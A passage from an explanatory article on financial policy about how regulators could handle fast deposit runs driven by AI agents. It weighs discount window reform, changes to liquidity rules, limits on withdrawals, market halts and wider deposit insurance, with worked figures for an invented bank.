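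In 2024, while he still led supervision, Barr said the agencies were considering requiring larger banks to hold enough central bank balances and pledged collateral to cover a share of their uninsured deposits. The agencies never adopted this requirement, though it is a better measure for a fast run than the liquidity coverage ratio, because it counts money that a bank can use at once and ties it to the depositors most likely to leave.

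That year the Federal Reserve also asked the public how the window worked in practice. Philip Jefferson, now its vice chair, said the Fed wanted to learn what banks considered "most costly or burdensome", according to American Banker's *Fed vice chair*.

*Fed fractures post-SVB consensus on emergency liquidity* (Kirkel and Xiao, 2026) reported in January that the Federal Reserve had changed direction, with new supervisory principles that favoured funding from the Home Loan Banks over preparing to use the discount window. Home Loan Banks served many banks well in 2023, but they raise their money by selling debt to investors and cannot create it on demand, as the Federal Reserve can. They are therefore a poor source of funding for a bank that needs $40bn within four minutes.

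On 10 February the agencies withdrew a 2017 set of questions and answers about the liquidity coverage ratio. They stressed that the rule had not changed and that banks could still rely on the answers, according to Orrick's *Prudential regulators rescind liquidity coverage ratio FAQs* (2026). The agencies also signalled that they planned to ask for comments on possible changes to the rule.

The most discussed change would let banks count some of what they could borrow at the discount window towards the ratio. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for this in March, with a cap on how much would count. He argued that existing rules push banks to use up everything else first, which makes borrowing from the window look desperate. In June the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, floated the idea too. He said Silicon Valley Bank had shown that banks cannot always sell securities fast enough to cover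 withdrawals, but he admitted that the problem of stigma remained unsolved (Ni, 2026, *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*).

Barr opposes the change, which he calls "just a way to lower liquidity requirements". He points out that government bonds pledged at the discount window already count in full, so the change would matter only for assets such as corporate loans. Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Fed, planned to call it "unwise", according to *Former Richmond Fed chief to oppose discount window reform* (Koroes, 2026).

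Whether the change would help in a fast run depends on how many loans banks have already pledged. Suppose the invented bank held only the $13.3bn that the ratio requires, and regulators let borrowing capacity cover a fifth of it, so that the bank could reduce its cash by about $2.7bn. If it had never pledged any loans and now pledged $50bn of them to qualify, the amount it could pay out at once would rise from $13.3bn to about $50.6bn. If it had already pledged them, the amount would fall from $53.3bn to $50.6bn. After the $1 trillion increase, many large banks are probably closer to the second case, which supports Barr's objection. Hill and Bessent's argument is stronger for banks that have pledged little, but many of those are too small for the ratio to apply to them.

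Bautzer (2026), in *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window*, reported in mid-October that a revision of the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) was close. No formal proposal appears to have followed by early December.

Officials agree more about making the discount window easier to use. Bowman wants the same procedures at all 12 Reserve Banks, which set their own and can treat similar banks and collateral differently. In September Jefferson described work to modernise the window, including coordination with the Home Loan Banks (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson*). If the Fed and the Home Loan Banks could transfer claims on collateral quickly, a bank would not have to choose between them months in advance.

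Barr would also like Fedwire to run almost continuously and more banks to use FedNow. A bank could then receive borrowed money on a Saturday, but its depositors could also move their money to other banks that day. In March 2023, regulators agreed on a guarantee over a weekend, while most large payments had stopped. Round-the-clock payments would remove that pause, so the Federal Reserve would have to lend around the clock too.

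### Foster's plan for live data

Representative Foster agrees that only the discount window can stop a run on a medium-sized bank. But he complains that the Federal Reserve would be working from a call report, a quarterly financial statement filed by banks that may be three months old. He wants regulators to have a real-time dashboard of what each bank owns and could pledge. He told Banking Dive that if a run started at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, officials could see the collateral and use it immediately.

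The biggest banks already have such systems for their own use, because they operate around the world at all hours. Small banks do not, and they often depend on outside companies for their software. Foster therefore proposes an open-source package, designated by the federal government, that would handle everything from a bank's accounts to its regulatory reports. Anyone could inspect the code, and banks could add their own features. He also sees the package as a defence against AI-assisted hacking, since experts would know which software to protect first. He suggests AI coding agents could write a first version, and hopes for a working example within six months to a year.

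If live data showed that a bank held $50bn of good loans, a Reserve Bank would need less time to decide how much to lend against them. But the bank would still need to pledge the loans in advance to give the Reserve Bank a legal claim on them. Most business loans also have no live market price, so the dashboard would have to rely on estimates. If thousands of banks used the same software, one serious bug could affect them all at once.

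Foster said that banks reporting in the same data format may still define a troubled mortgage differently. The Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 was supposed to move regulators towards common standards.

On 4 June, Foster told the heads of the banking agencies to come up with a plan for runs driven by AI agents. When Banking Dive asked him five days later whether regulators were receptive, he said only that they were working slowly on the data law and that Congress would hold a hearing on their progress. None of the agencies is known to have endorsed the dashboard or the shared software.

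### Slowing the withdrawals

A bank could also pay money out more slowly, for example by using a redemption gate, which stops large withdrawals when too many customers ask at once. Phillips thinks this would slow agents down but might give other depositors a reason to run. If customers of the invented bank know that the gate closes after $20bn of withdrawals, each will want to withdraw before that point, which an agent would be very good at doing.

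Money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and let customers withdraw daily, offer some evidence that the prospect of limits on withdrawals can prompt customers to leave early. From 2016, many American funds could suspend withdrawals or charge a fee for them once their most liquid assets fell below 30 percent of the total. In March 2020 investors withdrew more heavily from funds approaching that level, and in 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped allowing funds to suspend withdrawals on this basis. Bank depositors would have even more reason to leave early, because they need the money for wages and rent.

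Limiting each customer's withdrawals, rather than the bank's total, would give less of an advantage to whoever came first. Suppose everyone could withdraw a quarter of their balance per hour. Agents trying to move $60bn could take only $15bn in the first hour, and the bank's cash would last 80 minutes. A company with $10 million could probably still pay its staff, but one buying a building that afternoon might lose the deal. The limit would also have to apply all the time, or at least follow a fixed rule, because managers who switched it on during a crisis would be telling customers that the bank was in trouble.

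Banks can already delay some withdrawals, because they generally reserve the right to ask for seven days' notice before a customer takes money out of a savings account. They rarely use this right, and it does not cover checking accounts, where companies keep most of the money that agents could move quickly.

The authorities can stop a run on a single bank by closing it. That ends the withdrawals immediately but can start runs elsewhere, as Silicon Valley Bank's closure did.

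Stock exchanges deal with sudden falls by stopping trading in every share at once. Breeden told the Sintra forum that the Bank of England was considering circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or halt trading across a whole market if AI systems malfunctioned, Reuters reported (Seers, 2026). She thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does.

Breeden raised the idea of a halt for trading, but it would be much harder to do with deposits. Investors who cannot sell shares for an hour can still spend from their bank accounts. If regulators stopped payments from every bank, shops and employers would be affected within minutes, even those whose banks were safe. The United States has done this nationally once, when President Roosevelt closed all the banks for a week in March 1933. The closure ended a panic, but officials used the time to inspect banks and Congress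 passed an emergency law. An hour would be long enough to deny a false rumour or arrange a loan, but far too short to examine a bank in trouble.

The Bank of England is also considering "enhanced recovery", in which one bank would take over another's basic functions during a disruption. It is meant for failures of core computer systems, but something similar might let customers pay their bills while their own bank was closed. The second bank would need a guarantee of repayment.

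### Making the bank safer before a run

Phillips also considers requiring banks to hold more capital or liquid assets against accounts that customers have connected to outside software. Suppose agents have access to all $30bn of company deposits at the invented bank, and regulators assume all of it could leave. The bank's expected outflows rise from $13.3bn to $32.8bn, so it needs $12.8bn more cash than it has. If it could have earned 2.5 percentage points more by lending that money, the requirement costs it $320 million a year, almost a quarter of its $1.38bn profit. Phillips warns that such costs could make some small banks unprofitable.

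In return, the bank could pay out every dollar the agents might move without borrowing. But the requirement would be hard to apply while banks cannot tell which connected services are agents, and it would miss agents that log in with a customer's password.

His third option is to ban interest on connected accounts. This would discourage customers from using agents to find better rates, which is one of the main benefits agents offer. It would not deter a company that used an agent to protect $30 million from a bank failure.

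More equity would make a fire sale less dangerous. The bank loses 25 cents for each dollar it raises by selling assets at 80 cents on the dollar, so every extra $1bn of equity lets depositors withdraw another $4bn before those who stay begin to lose money. With $10bn of equity instead of $8bn, the amount they can withdraw before that point rises from $52bn to $60bn. Holding an extra $1bn of cash in place of loans raises it by only $1bn. But equity does not help the bank pay depositors in the first four minutes, so the bank would still need cash and borrowing.

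Wider deposit insurance has the advantage that nobody has to act during the run, and it doesn't have to cover everyone. If $70bn of the invented bank's deposits were uninsured, insuring $20bn of that would leave $50bn uninsured, too little to push the bank past the $52bn threshold. The bank would still need to borrow heavily if all $50bn left, but each depositor would have less reason to fear the others' withdrawals.

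The deposit insurance limit is still $250,000, and only Congress can change it. In May 2023 the FDIC looked at several ways to extend coverage and favoured much higher limits for the accounts businesses use for payments. A Senate bill introduced in 2025 would have covered some of those accounts up to $10 million. The software company with $30 million would still have $20 million uninsured, but most small firms would have no reason to run.

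Krogstrup and colleagues warn that wider insurance could cost taxpayers a great deal unless banks paid for it in advance, and that banks might behave less prudently if their depositors stopped caring about risk. The second concern is real but easy to overstate. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors had almost no insurance, yet most of them paid little attention to its published bond losses until the day before the run.

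By early December 2026, few of these measures were in force.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Rule, for large banks only |
| Pledging collateral at the discount window in advance | Voluntary, though guidance encourages it |
| Counting pledged loans towards the ratio | Supported by senior officials, but not formally proposed |
| Higher insurance for business payment accounts | FDIC recommendation and a Senate bill, not law |
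| Live data on pledgeable assets and shared software | Foster's idea |
| Emergency limits on bank withdrawals | Idea |
| More liquid assets, or no interest, for agent-connected accounts | Ideas discussed by Phillips |
| Market-wide halts | Under consideration in Britain for trading, only an idea for deposits |

### Have other authorities looked at deposits?

Most central banks that have examined AI have focused on markets. The Bank of England told Parliament in April 2026 that it was running simulations of AI risks and denied that it was waiting to see what happened. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the tests would look for herding among AI trading agents.

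In his foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, Vujčić raises much the same concerns about AI as in the remarks that EconoTimes reported alongside Barr's. He also raises concerns about high share valuations and introduces a chapter on the effects of AI adoption, but he does not mention agents withdrawing deposits. He considers euro area banks well placed to absorb shocks, partly because they hold plenty of liquid assets. However, enough liquid assets for a 30-day test may not cover heavy withdrawals in a single afternoon.

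Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund spoke at Sintra on the same day as Breeden. *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2026) covers lending, trading and risk management but not deposits, though its general point about speed applies to them too. Adrian said AI can shorten the time between information, decision and action, which may help in normal times and amplify stress in bad ones. He also doubted that circuit breakers would work as well outside exchanges, where trading is scattered and no single operator can stop it. Deposits are similarly spread across thousands of banks and several payment networks.

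Krogstrup, then a governor of Denmark's central bank, and her colleagues did write about deposits, and thought AI could help banks as well as depositors. A bank's software could spot an unusual pattern of withdrawals and manage the bank's cash faster than its staff could. It might detect the run in the first ten seconds and prepare a loan request, leaving most of the four minutes for the people who have to approve it.

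Krogstrup and colleagues also consider central bank digital currencies, which would let households and companies keep money directly at the central bank. An agent would then have a completely safe place to send deposits, possibly in an account its owner had already opened. Some central banks planning such currencies are considering a cap on each customer's holdings, so that a frightened depositor could move only part of her savings there. Krogstrup and colleagues add that if people can already move money between ordinary banks almost instantly, even an unlimited digital currency might not make runs any faster.
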